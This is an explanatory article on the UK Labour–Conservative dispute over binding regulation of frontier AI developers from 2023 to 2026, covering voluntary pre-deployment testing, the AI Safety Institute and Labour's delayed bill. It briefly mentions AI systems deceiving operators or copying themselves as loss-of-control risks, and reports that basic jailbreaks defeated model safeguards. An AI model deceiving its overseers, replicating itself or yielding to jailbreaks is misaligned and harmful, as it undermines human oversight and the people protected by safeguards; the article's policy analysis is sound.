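# Labour, the Conservatives and statutory regulation of frontier AI companies in the UK

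## Sunak's government chooses voluntary testing (2023)

Since 2023, Britain's Labour and Conservative parties have disagreed about whether the law should bind the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government relied on voluntary testing agreements with companies and held that legislation should wait. Labour promised to compel developers to report their plans and share the results of their safety tests. It won the July 2024 election but had introduced no such bill by early December 2026.

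Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and their cost means that only a few companies build them. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who served as Sunak's representative for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, spoke to MPs about these models a week after the summit. The transcript of the hearing, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), records him saying that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT. He expected the models of 2024 to cost between 10 and 100 times as much, and said that neither officials nor developers could tell in advance what those models would be able to do. This uncertainty led to interest in pre-deployment testing, in which evaluators examine a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards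 before its release.

A government can obtain such testing by agreement or by law. A company that backs out of a voluntary agreement risks bad publicity and the displeasure of ministers, but it breaks no law. If an Act of Parliament imposes the duty, courts can enforce it and Parliament can attach penalties to it. Passing an Act takes much longer, however, and a promise to legislate can stall at any step. A party normally puts the promise in its manifesto, the programme it publishes before a general election, and once in office includes it in a King's Speech, which opens a session of Parliament and sets out the laws that ministers plan. Ministers then introduce a bill, which the elected Commons and the unelected Lords each debate and amend over several stages before the monarch's assent makes it an Act.

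### The white paper and its gap

Sunak's government set out its general approach in March 2023 in a white paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* listed five principles for AI across the economy: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators would apply them in their own fields with the powers they already had. Ministers ruled out a new AI regulator and, at first, any new legal duty. They expected eventually to require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but said they would drop this plan if their monitoring showed that regulators were managing without such a duty.

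The scheme dealt with uses of AI. The medicines regulator could act on a diagnostic tool, and the Information Commissioner on a misuse of personal data, but no regulator was responsible for examining a general-purpose model before thousands of businesses built on it. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official who gave evidence alongside Clifford, acknowledged that "the gap has been on the safety side" and said that this was why the government was investing there. The money went to a Frontier AI Taskforce inside government, which had an initial £100 million and was chaired by the investor Ian Hogarth. Sunak had signalled in July 2023 that he did not think a law had to come first, telling MPs that the early stages might need only access to the models and people to evaluate them, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023).

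### Sunak's argument for testing first

Sunak made the full case at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, six days before the summit opened at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he first warned that AI could make chemical or biological weapons easier to build and that, in the most unlikely cases, people could lose control of it altogether. He said nobody needed to lose sleep over this, but the consequences would be serious enough that leaders had to act.

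Sunak argued that the only people testing the models were the companies that made them. Those companies were competing to build the best models fastest and did not always understand what their own products might become capable of, so the public should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He also said that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. Clifford later explained that private firms do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them. Sunak nonetheless announced that Britain would not rush to regulate. He called the presumption in favour of innovation "a point of principle" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. The state should therefore build its own capacity to test models, he said, and he would set up an AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do it. Taking questions afterwards,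 he said that understanding would come first, with "something more practical down the line", as City AM reported in *Rishi Sunak*.

If commercial rivalry makes the companies' own tests unreliable, and if some tests depend on secret knowledge, then the state needs its own testers. It does not follow that companies should be free to turn those testers away. Not knowing what a model can do is a good reason for Parliament not to write detailed rules about how models must behave, because it would be guessing. It is a much weaker reason not to require developers to notify the government of a new model and let officials examine it, since Parliament could pass such a law without knowing what the examiners would find, and officials need access more when they know less about a model.

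Rivalry between the companies is also an argument against a voluntary scheme. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before release, when no significant competitor offered a similar product. He thought the commercial pressure to release the next version early would be "very large", since every month of testing would delay customers' access to the model. A company under that pressure has a motive to cut short the government's tests as well as its own.

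The difficulty of drafting a law was a better defence than the one Sunak gave, but it justified only taking a year or so over the drafting, or passing a short Act that left the technical definitions to later regulations. It did not justify a permanent voluntary arrangement. Even a law confined to access has to define which models it covers and what access means, and in autumn 2023 officials were still working on both. They conceded in AISI's founding paper that the term "frontier AI" was contested. Clifford described the access agreements under negotiation as very complex, since they touched on trade secrets, intellectual property and security. A statute drafted in a hurry might have caught the wrong models.

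Academics at Oxford objected the same day in *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). Brent Mittelstadt, director of research at the Oxford Internet Institute, called Sunak's premise that AI is poorly understood "overly bleak" and said it overlooked years of research into how AI works and what harm it does. He also thought Sunak had the order backwards. He argued that legislators should first state the values AI systems must respect and then leave companies to build accordingly, as European legislators had done with the 1995 Data Protection Directive and anti-discrimination laws. If legislators waited for the technology to stop changing, they would end up regulating whatever companies had chosen to make.

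Mittelstadt's examples work well for privacy and bias, where everyone can already identify the wrong and only the means of committing it is new. They help less with the questions Sunak wanted his testers to answer, such as whether a particular unreleased model could help someone make a biological weapon. Someone has to test the model to find out, because a statement of values cannot settle the question.

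His colleagues held different views. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher, cited the history of car safety as evidence that no industry can regulate itself, and thought Sunak's speech echoed the views of the large technology companies. Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer, doubted that speculation about long-term risks was worth much without data. He wanted independent researchers to study the dangerous behaviour of driverless taxis in San Francisco, and said regulation might be necessary if the companies would not hand over their records. That is close to an argument for compulsory access, though he was discussing taxis rather than frontier AI. Matthias Holweg of the Saïd Business School dismissed the whole British effort. He expected companies to comply with one global standard, probably the European Union's AI Act, and thought whatever Britain decided would be irrelevant to most of them. That would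 apply to a statute as much as to Sunak's delay.

### The testing agreement of 2 November

On the summit's second day, Sunak chaired a session for governments he regarded as like-minded and for the leading developers. The session produced the voluntary testing agreement, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union took part. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. (Clifford counted nine, presumably treating Google and Google DeepMind as one.) China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's general statement on AI risks, but took no part in this session. Clifford said the organisers had never intended it to, because the talks concerned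 security cooperation between allies, and Chinese and Western developers did not serve each other's markets.

The participants accepted that new models should undergo rigorous risk assessment before and after deployment. Developers would run their own safety tests. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also tested the models, above all for dangers to national security, dangers to public safety and serious harm to society. They planned to invest in testing staff, share results with other countries where a model would be used, and work towards common standards.

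The wording is weak throughout. Governments "plan to" do things, the companies "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, and no company promises to hand over a model before release. Clifford described the deal to MPs in firmer terms, as an agreement by the companies to work with governments on pre-deployment tests for the most extreme risks. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called it a landmark and welcomed the companies' willingness to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had. Three leading developers had indeed agreed that summer to give the taskforce access to their models, but the arrangement rested mostly on those separate understandings and on goodwill, and very little on the published text. The governments' role in outside testing extended to models "developed within their countries", and most of the companies on the list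 were American. The participants added that this did not affect the right of other governments to protect their citizens from models in use on their territory, but they did not say how such a government would get access to a model in time.

AISI came into being the same day, when Sunak made the taskforce permanent. (Labour ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.) Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on AI safety, and to pass information between companies, governments and researchers. The first evaluations would cover four areas:

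- capabilities that a criminal or terrorist could exploit, for instance in cyber-attacks or weapons;
- effects on society, such as bias and manipulation;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security;
- abilities that could lead to loss of human control, such as deceiving operators or making copies of itself.

Ministers promised to fund the taskforce at its 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, as long as it was still needed.

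The access AISI could ask for depended on how a company planned to release its model. Clifford gave the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a rule of thumb. If customers would use the model through a chatbot, officials should be able to test it through a chatbot. If customers could fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data, the tests had to cover that too. If the company planned to publish the model for anyone to alter, the testers needed the whole model. For other models, officials were not asking at that stage for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies promised officials not to log their queries or use them in later versions, to keep the tests out of the product.

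A company that refused faced no penalty. Clifford said of the agreement, "Again, it is not a law." He said the parties could in theory "walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had joined in good faith. AISI had no power to demand a model, fine a developer or delay a release. Ministers wrote in the founding paper that it was not a regulator, that its work would "depend on access to frontier AI systems", and that it would neither certify a system as safe nor take responsibility for any decision to release one. If its testers found something alarming, they could tell the company and the government. Ministers hoped that companies would then act, and said they were still developing the process for this.

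Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all praised the new body in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Their praise was plausibly sincere, but it required little of them. Australia, one of the participating governments, was more reserved. The UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* quotes its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that voluntary commitments were good "but will not be meaningful without more accountability".

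At his closing press conference, a journalist asked Sunak whether a non-binding deal was enough. He answered that "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary", LBC reported in *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023). He said he was not starting on them yet because legislation takes time and governments had to move faster. Ministers also needed to know exactly what they were legislating for, which they would learn from AISI's tests. He added that the companies were cooperating so far.

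This was a narrower position than Sunak had taken a week earlier, when not rushing to regulate was a matter of principle. The dispute was now about timing, and his first reason, that Parliament is slow, is weak. It justifies testing before an Act is passed, but it does not explain why officials could not begin drafting a bill during the tests, and if anything a slow process is a reason to start early. His second reason is stronger, since results from real tests would make for a better law. But AISI could collect those results only from companies that chose to let it in, so it would have the least evidence on the developers most likely to need compelling.

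### Conservatives who wanted a law

Labour responded to the summit by promising binding rules, as the Guernsey Press reported in *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023), but Sunak was also under pressure from his own side. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines a department and makes recommendations, which ministers may ignore. In 2023 six of its eleven members were Conservatives, including the chair, Greg Clark, a former cabinet minister. On 31 August the committee called for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in that November's King's Speech. It argued that the coming session would be the last before a general election, and that if ministers didn't legislate then, a new law was unlikely before late 2025. By then, the committee argued, the EU's AI Act might have become the standard that everyone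 followed, even if Britain could have designed something better.

The members wanted a modest bill that would turn the white paper's "due regard" idea into a legal duty on existing regulators. They also wanted ministers to check whether any regulator needed new powers. The bill would not have obliged OpenAI or Google DeepMind to submit a model for testing.

The King's Speech of 7 November contained no AI bill. Clark called this disappointing in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023), and warned that by 2025 it might be too late for Britain's approach to become the international standard. At the hearing with Clifford and Mian the next day, another Conservative, Tracey Crouch, asked why ministers thought a bill unnecessary. Mian answered that DSIT had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they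 needed. His answer addressed the committee's bill but not frontier developers, whom no regulator was supervising.

Clark tried again in the Commons on 9 November. Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State at DSIT, replied that "we will eventually have to legislate" but should not hurry, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). She did not say what the law would contain or what would trigger it, and she gave her conditions only in a policy paper the following year. In its formal reply to the committee on 16 November, the government repeated that it wanted to learn more about AI's capabilities and risks before legislating, as the law firm Wiggin noted in *Governance of AI Report*.

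Six days later Chris Holmes, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill. He had done well in the ballot that lets members of either House propose laws without the government's backing. Holmes (2023) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* that a high place in the ballot gives a bill a good chance of a full debate but a slim chance of becoming law. His draft would have created an AI Authority to monitor the use and regulation of AI, and would have put principles matching those of the white paper into statute. *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords* (SCL, 2023) reports that it would also have required any organisation developing, deploying or using AI to be open about doing so and to test its systems thoroughly. These duties would have applied to a high-street bank with a chatbot as well as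 to a frontier developer, and ministers would have had to fill in most of the detail later through regulations.

Holmes argued, contrary to Sunak's presumption, that waiting was the real risk to innovation. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* dates his bill's third reading in the Lords to 10 May 2024, but the general election ended the session before the Commons could debate it. He introduced it again in March 2025, when Labour was in government and was also in no hurry to legislate.

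## Labour promises binding rules and the Conservatives set conditions for a law (November 2023 to July 2024)

Labour made its promise on 2 November 2023, the day Sunak announced the testing agreement, and said it would act urgently. Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, wanted to require frontier developers to report to the government before training a model above a certain capability threshold, to carry out safety tests under independent oversight, and to meet tough information security standards. The security requirement appears in Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* but not in Nina Lloyd's fuller account in The Independent.

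Advance notice was the boldest of the three. The Bletchley agreement covered testing models around the time of their release, whereas Labour wanted to be told about a model before its developer began training it. Kyle called Sunak "inaction man" and argued that, having warned of grave risks to national security, Sunak could not then refuse to hurry.

### The lesson of social media

Kyle made his main argument three months later, on 4 February 2024, when he told the BBC that Labour would "move from a voluntary code to a statutory code". He was starting a week of meetings with American officials and technology companies. Developers would have to "release all of the test data" and tell the government what they were testing for, according to Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*. The plan still included advance notice and independent oversight. The demand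 for test data was new, and press accounts no longer mentioned information security.

His reason was that legislators and regulators had been "behind the curve" on social media and should not repeat the mistake, Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing* reported. At the time, an American senator had just accused Mark Zuckerberg of having blood on his hands, and the mother of Brianna Ghey, a murdered British teenager, was calling for tighter controls on social media for under-16s.

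The comparison with social media is strongest as an argument about information. Social media companies knew far more than any legislator about how teenagers used their products, and Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on the subject, until 2023. By then the platforms had huge numbers of users and were much harder to change. If the companies had been required to share their internal findings with the government from the start, ministers would at least have had no excuse for not knowing. Kyle similarly wanted to see AI developers' results, but he proposed no rules about how they should build their models.

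It works less well for the harms he had in mind. Computing reported his concern that chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content could damage vulnerable people, especially the young. These harms come from everyday products, often cheap ones. A law confined to the most capable models would not cover a small deepfake app, and officials would learn little from a pre-release test about how months of conversation with a chatbot affect a fifteen-year-old. AISI was mainly looking for dangers that had not yet materialised, such as expert help with a biological weapon.

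A Conservative could also have used social media to argue for waiting, because Parliament had waited before passing the Online Safety Act and so knew what it was legislating against. But people were harmed in the meantime, and nobody would choose to learn about biological attacks that way. The history of social media was a sound reason for Kyle to demand information early, but a much weaker reason to think that a law on frontier models would protect the children he was talking about.

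Most objections at the time concerned cost and detail. Tim Wright, a technology lawyer at the firm Fladgate, told Computing that the plans seemed "laudable at first blush" but needed much more work to avoid discouraging investment. Andrew Griffith, the Conservative science minister, said Labour did "not have a plan" for balancing safety with growth. Ministers were also under pressure not to focus too much on safety, since a House of Lords committee had just warned that doing so could make Britain miss an AI "goldrush".

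### Donelan's conditions for a law

Donelan had told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2023 that there would be no AI bill before the election. "The key here is timing," she said, according to the committee's final report on AI. On 6 February 2024, two days after Kyle's interview, her department set out in its response to the white paper consultation when it would be willing to legislate.

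In this document, the UK government conceded that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities", even though their systems posed some of the greatest potential risks. It expected every country to want compulsory measures eventually, covering the design, development and deployment of such systems. It also outlined how a law might determine which developers to cover. Officials would set "dynamic thresholds", which they could move as the technology advanced, and would at first forecast a model's capabilities from the computing power used to train it and its scores on tests in areas of risk. Developers of models above the thresholds might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks in set ways or meet rules on corporate governance. The government had no plans for a bill, but it had now published more about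 how one might work than Labour, which was promising one.

Ministers would consider legislating only if they concluded that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- they had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- they could not be confident that every relevant company would carry out its voluntary commitments effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
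- compulsory measures would reduce risk significantly without doing undue damage to innovation and competition.

Ministers argued that even a narrow law, if introduced too soon, could miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. The first two objections, like Sunak's appeal to ignorance, are much weaker against a duty to notify the government and hand over test results, particularly if officials can change the threshold. Such a duty would also be a comparatively light burden, because a developer that tests its models already has the results. When ministers set their conditions, they did not distinguish such a duty from other "binding measures", and postponed them all.

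The conditions were also hard for anyone outside government to apply, because ministers attached no number or date to any of them. The government knew whether companies were keeping their commitments, but outsiders mostly did not. Yet ministers themselves wrote that "intense competition" between developers called for vigilance, and that commercial incentives might not always match the public good. In May 2024 the science committee asked the government to say what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a certain level of model performance or of computing power used in training. It also wanted quarterly reports to Parliament on whether AI developments had met those criteria. The committee noted a Financial Times report from April that officials were beginning to draft legislation, probably with limits on the production of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. According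 to Parallel Parliament, Donelan was still telling MPs that month that "we will not rush to legislate".

Kyle tried to use Donelan's concession against her. On 21 February he told the Commons that the government's own paper said all countries would need mandatory reporting of frontier AI, and that the United States and the EU had "already done it", according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). He asked why Donelan was waiting for a Labour government to keep the country safe.

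He overstated his case. The paper predicted compulsory measures in general and mentioned reporting only as something the United States was exploring, and the European Parliament did not ratify the AI Act until March. His American example was better, because President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a Cold War emergency law to impose reporting and safety-testing requirements on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A government could therefore set a workable threshold quickly, even if a later president could withdraw the order. Donelan did not address the comparison, replying that she would not "take any lectures from the Opposition" and pointing to AISI's pre-deployment testing. Her defence therefore depended on how much of that testing AISI was doing.

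### Whether companies let the testers in

By early February, AISI had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing, its chair reported in *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024). *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relayed a Financial Times report that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault. The government said it would share findings "as appropriate" and "would expect" developers to act on any risks it found before launch, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. Google DeepMind said it was working with AISI, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment. The companies had their own interest in the answers to these questions, which a statute would normally settle.

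On 17 April Greg Clark, the committee's Conservative chair, asked Donelan to confirm that AISI had received the new models that developers were about to release. He also asked whether developers had made changes when AISI requested them, according to Parallel Parliament. She said AISI was testing models before and after deployment but she could not say which, because the information was "highly commercially sensitive". In January 2026 a Labour minister similarly told an MP who asked about access to particular companies' models that the government gave no "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

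Two days after Clark's question, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the AI Safety Institute (AISI) access to a model, Gemini, before release. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had yet to do so, according to the science committee's summary of the article. AISI's chair gave a partial answer on 20 May in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), confirming that it had tested one frontier model before deployment. He also reported "real engagement from the leading companies" and promised to share more in due course. The results AISI published that day were for five models already on the market. The testers found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions, could defeat the safeguards.

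The next day, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made further voluntary commitments, including a promise not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist leading an international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. On 28 May the science committee said the reports about access were a serious concern if true, and asked the government to name any developer that had refused and to publish its reasons. Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether it had tested every model the companies had agreed to provide, and received no reply. The general election was weeks away, and the committee addressed many of its recommendations to the next government.

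When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 21 June, shortly before polling day, it disclosed that AISI had tested the model beforehand. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this "a rare move" and reported that AISI was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

At least two developers had cooperated. OpenAI and Meta may not have refused, since a company that has "yet to" grant access may still be negotiating. The committee thought a refusal would have broken the agreement, but the agreement was worded so loosely that this is unclear. Donelan's test was stricter, because it depended on whether ministers could be confident in all the relevant companies. Seven months after Bletchley, there was public evidence of access before release for only two of them. If that was the full picture, one of her conditions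 for a law had been met or nearly met.

### From Tech Week to the manifesto

On 12 June, three weeks before the election, Kyle returned to the pledge before entrepreneurs and investors at London Tech Week. Davies reports in *Labour promises to get tougher on AI safety* that Kyle said Labour would keep AISI, "put it on a statutory footing" and legislate to make frontier developers release their safety data. The promise of a statutory footing was new. It could have meant that Parliament would give AISI legal powers, or only that a later minister could not abolish it without an Act. In the reported remarks, Kyle did not mention advance notice or independent oversight.

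Kyle had also changed his tone, and now said Labour did not "seek to disrupt the voluntary code". The law would maintain the standards companies had already accepted and require "any new entrants into the market" to meet them too. Ministers had made a similar point in Donelan's paper, warning that voluntary arrangements would be much harder to run if more firms began building highly capable systems. The Conservatives were offering the sector more than £1.5 billion for computing clusters, though Davies noted that they had announced it the previous autumn.

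Labour published its manifesto the next day. Computer Weekly reported that it promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and, in the same sentence, a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The sentence did not mention a threshold, test data, oversight or a role for AISI. The law firm Akin Gump's *UK Labour Party's Manifesto Introduces Regulation of AI* (2024) pointed out that Labour had not confirmed which companies it meant. Manifestos are often brief on technical subjects, and Kyle's earlier statements still showed what he had in mind. But voters had endorsed only the general promise, which a minister could keep with either a strong or a weak law.

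### One model under both schemes

Suppose a developer plans to start training a new model in January and release it in October. The table shows what would happen to the model under the voluntary agreement and under the code that Kyle described between November 2023 and June 2024, taking all his proposals together.

| Stage | Voluntary testing agreement | Labour's statutory code |
|---|---|---|
| January, before training | The developer need not tell the government anything. | If the model will exceed the capability threshold, the developer must tell the government before training starts. |
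| Spring, during training | The developer chooses its own tests and security. | The developer must meet security standards and tell the government what it is testing for. |
| Summer, before release | AISI may ask to test the model. The developer may agree, refuse or limit access. | The developer must run safety tests under independent oversight and give the government all the test data. |
| September, after a worrying result | If AISI made the discovery, it can tell the developer and ministers, who expect a fix before launch. If the developer made it, the developer may keep it private. | The government learns of the result from the data, whoever made the discovery. |
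| October, release | The developer decides. AISI may publish some of its own findings. | The developer still decides, unless Parliament adds a power to stop it. |

The government gains most in September. Labour's code would legally require a developer to disclose an alarming result from its own tests. Under the voluntary agreement, the developer could refuse AISI access and release the model without telling anyone about the result.

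The January duty is harder to put into practice, because a developer cannot measure the capabilities of a model it has not trained. Labour would have had to base its threshold on a forecast or on a substitute such as computing power. Donelan's officials had suggested using both, and the Americans had chosen computing power. Kyle never said which he preferred, where he would set the threshold or who would revise it.

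Kyle promised AISI access to test data, but it is also unclear whether it would have had access to the models themselves. Under the voluntary agreement, willing developers let government specialists run their own tests, including tests for national security risks. Read literally, Labour's code would have allowed a reluctant developer to comply by handing over the complete results of weak tests. The independent overseer was presumably meant to prevent this, but Labour did not say who it would be. If Parliament had given AISI this role and the right to demand models, the code would have been far stronger than the agreement. Without that right, AISI would still have needed companies' cooperation to examine their models, which may be why Kyle was anxious not to disrupt the existing arrangement.

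Labour did not explain how it would enforce the law against companies based mainly in the United States, and it proposed neither penalties for a developer that stayed silent nor a power to stop a release. An official who read the data in September and concluded that the model was dangerous would have had better grounds for objecting than under Sunak's scheme, but no stated power to do more. The Conservatives had not settled this either, though they asked in their February paper when it might be necessary to pause a model's development.

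### Timing and principle

By February 2024 both parties agreed that Britain would need a law, that it should bind only the few developers of the most capable models, and that AISI should continue. Their disagreement about timing was also smaller than it seemed, because Donelan had ruled out a bill before the election. The practical choice was between a Labour government that had promised a bill and a Conservative government that would wait until its conditions were met.

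Donelan and Kyle did differ on one principle, the burden of proof. Donelan thought ministers should show that voluntary measures were failing before legislating. Kyle thought a company building a potentially dangerous system owed the state information from the outset, however well it had behaved. Even a perfect record of cooperation would not have answered his argument, because the next company might not cooperate. Kyle's position is stronger on disclosure, because the government needs the information to judge whether the voluntary scheme is working.

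The case for going beyond disclosure was weaker in 2024. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a 2026 appeal to the Labour politician Andy Burnham to carry out the pledge, Ritchie concedes that the pledge's original justification "leaned heavily on hypothetical future AI capabilities". Donelan's worry about legislating before anyone understood the risks therefore had some force against a broad law, and Labour had not said how broad its law would be. The party had promised in November 2023 to act urgently, but its manifesto gave no date, so a Labour minister who came to share Donelan's caution could put off the bill without contradicting the manifesto.

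## Labour in office delays its AI bill (July 2024 to summer 2026)

Labour won the election on 4 July 2024. Keir Starmer became prime minister and Kyle took charge of DSIT. Many people expected the King to announce an AI bill when he opened Parliament thirteen days later, according to Euronews (2024), but his speech contained only one sentence on AI. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), he said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on" developers of the most powerful models.

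Labour's manifesto had promised to make AI safe "by introducing binding regulation". Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the new wording "somewhat more tentative". The government now said only that it would seek to legislate, and the word "appropriate" left ministers free to decide what the law should contain. They were still promising legislation, though, and still only for the most powerful models.

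The lack of a named AI bill mattered more than the softer verb. The official text names each planned bill in square brackets after the sentence describing it. The sentence on workers' rights, just before the one on AI, ends with "Employment Rights Bill", but the AI sentence has no bill name after it. Coulter, in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models*, counted more than 35 new bills in the programme and no specific law on AI.

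With the speech, ministers publish briefing notes that outline each named bill. Deniston, Edwards and Bond, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, found nothing in the notes about what an AI law would contain. They suggested that a new government with competing priorities might not have worked out the detail yet. That was plausible, although Kyle had been describing his plan since the previous November. Governments can introduce bills that were not in the speech, so Kyle could still have legislated that session. But MPs had no outline to examine and no timetable to hold him to, and ministers could delay the law without being seen to drop an announced bill.

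### Kyle's narrow bill

On 26 July Kyle said the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation", according to PoliticsHome's *The stakes are too high* (2025). Computing reported that he also promised technology companies a narrow bill, not a "Christmas tree bill" to which politicians could attach every other concern about AI.

Kyle gave more detail at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024. He said the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", according to an extract from the newspaper in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*. The bill would make such agreements legally binding on the leading developers. It would also turn AISI, then part of his department, into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day.

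Accounts of the bill's timing differed. In the Financial Times extract, Kyle promises legislation within a year, but also a bill "in the current parliament", which can last until 2029. Tech Monitor understood him to mean the current session, which ended in spring 2026. Linklaters, in *UK's new government makes moves on AI safety*, expected a bill in 2025. Ministers missed both the 2025 and spring 2026 dates.

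On 21 November, two weeks after the conference, Kyle's science minister, Lord Vallance, cast doubt on what the bill would do. He told the Lords that the government would place binding requirements on the few companies building the most advanced models, put AISI on a statutory footing and hold an "extensive consultation". But when peers asked about mandatory safety testing, he said the voluntary model, which made companies want to come to AISI, "is the correct one", according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024).

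This is hard to reconcile with Kyle's promise to make the testing agreements binding. Vallance may have meant that the law would hold companies to their own published promises, but that AISI would still need their consent to test a model. The government's reply to the science committee supports this reading. It said a statutory footing would strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

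Vallance had better evidence than Donelan that voluntary testing was working. He said AISI now had access to models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, before and after release. In April, OpenAI had reportedly not yet given any pre-release access. AISI had also just published a detailed report on its pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This progress made a law less urgent, but Kyle's earlier argument that the next company might refuse still applied.

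Kyle made a version of that argument to the Commons science committee on 3 December. He said nobody could go on television and justify leaving such a powerful technology to a voluntary code among the companies. He wanted AISI at arm's length so that no minister, "including me", could play games with it. But he also assured the industry that he would not change the code and was "merely putting it on to a statutory footing" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024).

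The existing code contained none of the duties that Kyle had proposed in opposition, such as notice before training, so enacting it unchanged would not have imposed them. If Parliament had copied the loosely worded Bletchley text into law, courts would have had almost nothing to enforce.

In a correction to the transcript, however, Kyle asked the committee to read "the voluntary code" as "the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits". Those commitments included the companies' promise at Seoul not to develop or deploy a system that remained too risky. An Act that made this promise binding and appointed someone to enforce it might have let them stop a release, a power Kyle had not proposed even in opposition. His bill could therefore have been nearly empty or very strict, depending on which commitments the drafters used and who decided whether a company had reduced a risk enough.

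### Growth, Paris and a new name for AISI

In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Kyle had commissioned from Matt Clifford the previous July to promote growth. Kyle told MPs that it would help create "one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world" (Hansard, 2025). Ministers repeated the promise of a statutory AISI in their response to the plan, as SCL noted, so they had not abandoned the law. But the legislation had become a small part of a programme for attracting data centres and getting businesses to use AI.

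The next month France held a summit in Paris, the successor to Bletchley and Seoul. Britain had commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety for the summit, and Kyle, in a letter to the science committee's chair, called the report "a landmark moment for international collaboration on AI safety". On 11 February Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which about 60 countries supported. The government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The declaration was not binding, so the refusal had no direct effect on the bill, but it put Britain alongside an American administration hostile to AI regulation.

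Kyle announced three days later, at the Munich Security Conference, that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the committee's chair that the new name better reflected the institute's work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. According to Hansard, he said in his statement to Parliament that the team had always had these priorities. That was mostly true, but the institute's founding paper had also listed societal effects such as bias, which do not fit easily under security.

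The new name gave AISI no new powers, but it did not rule them out. National security was the strongest ground for compulsory testing, so a government preparing a short bill on those tests might well have renamed the institute first. Later in February, however, Labour sources told the Guardian that ministers had meant to publish the bill before Christmas but now did not expect to do so before the summer, because they wanted to stay aligned with Donald Trump's administration.

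### The bill grows and then disappears

By June 2025 Kyle instead wanted a "comprehensive" bill that would cover copyright as well as safety and would not be ready until the following summer, according to press reports summarised in *UK delays AI bill at pivotal moment* (Hockley, 2025). Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*, citing the Guardian, put the delay at a year or more. Ministers expected to introduce the bill in the next parliamentary session, which sources thought might open in May 2026.

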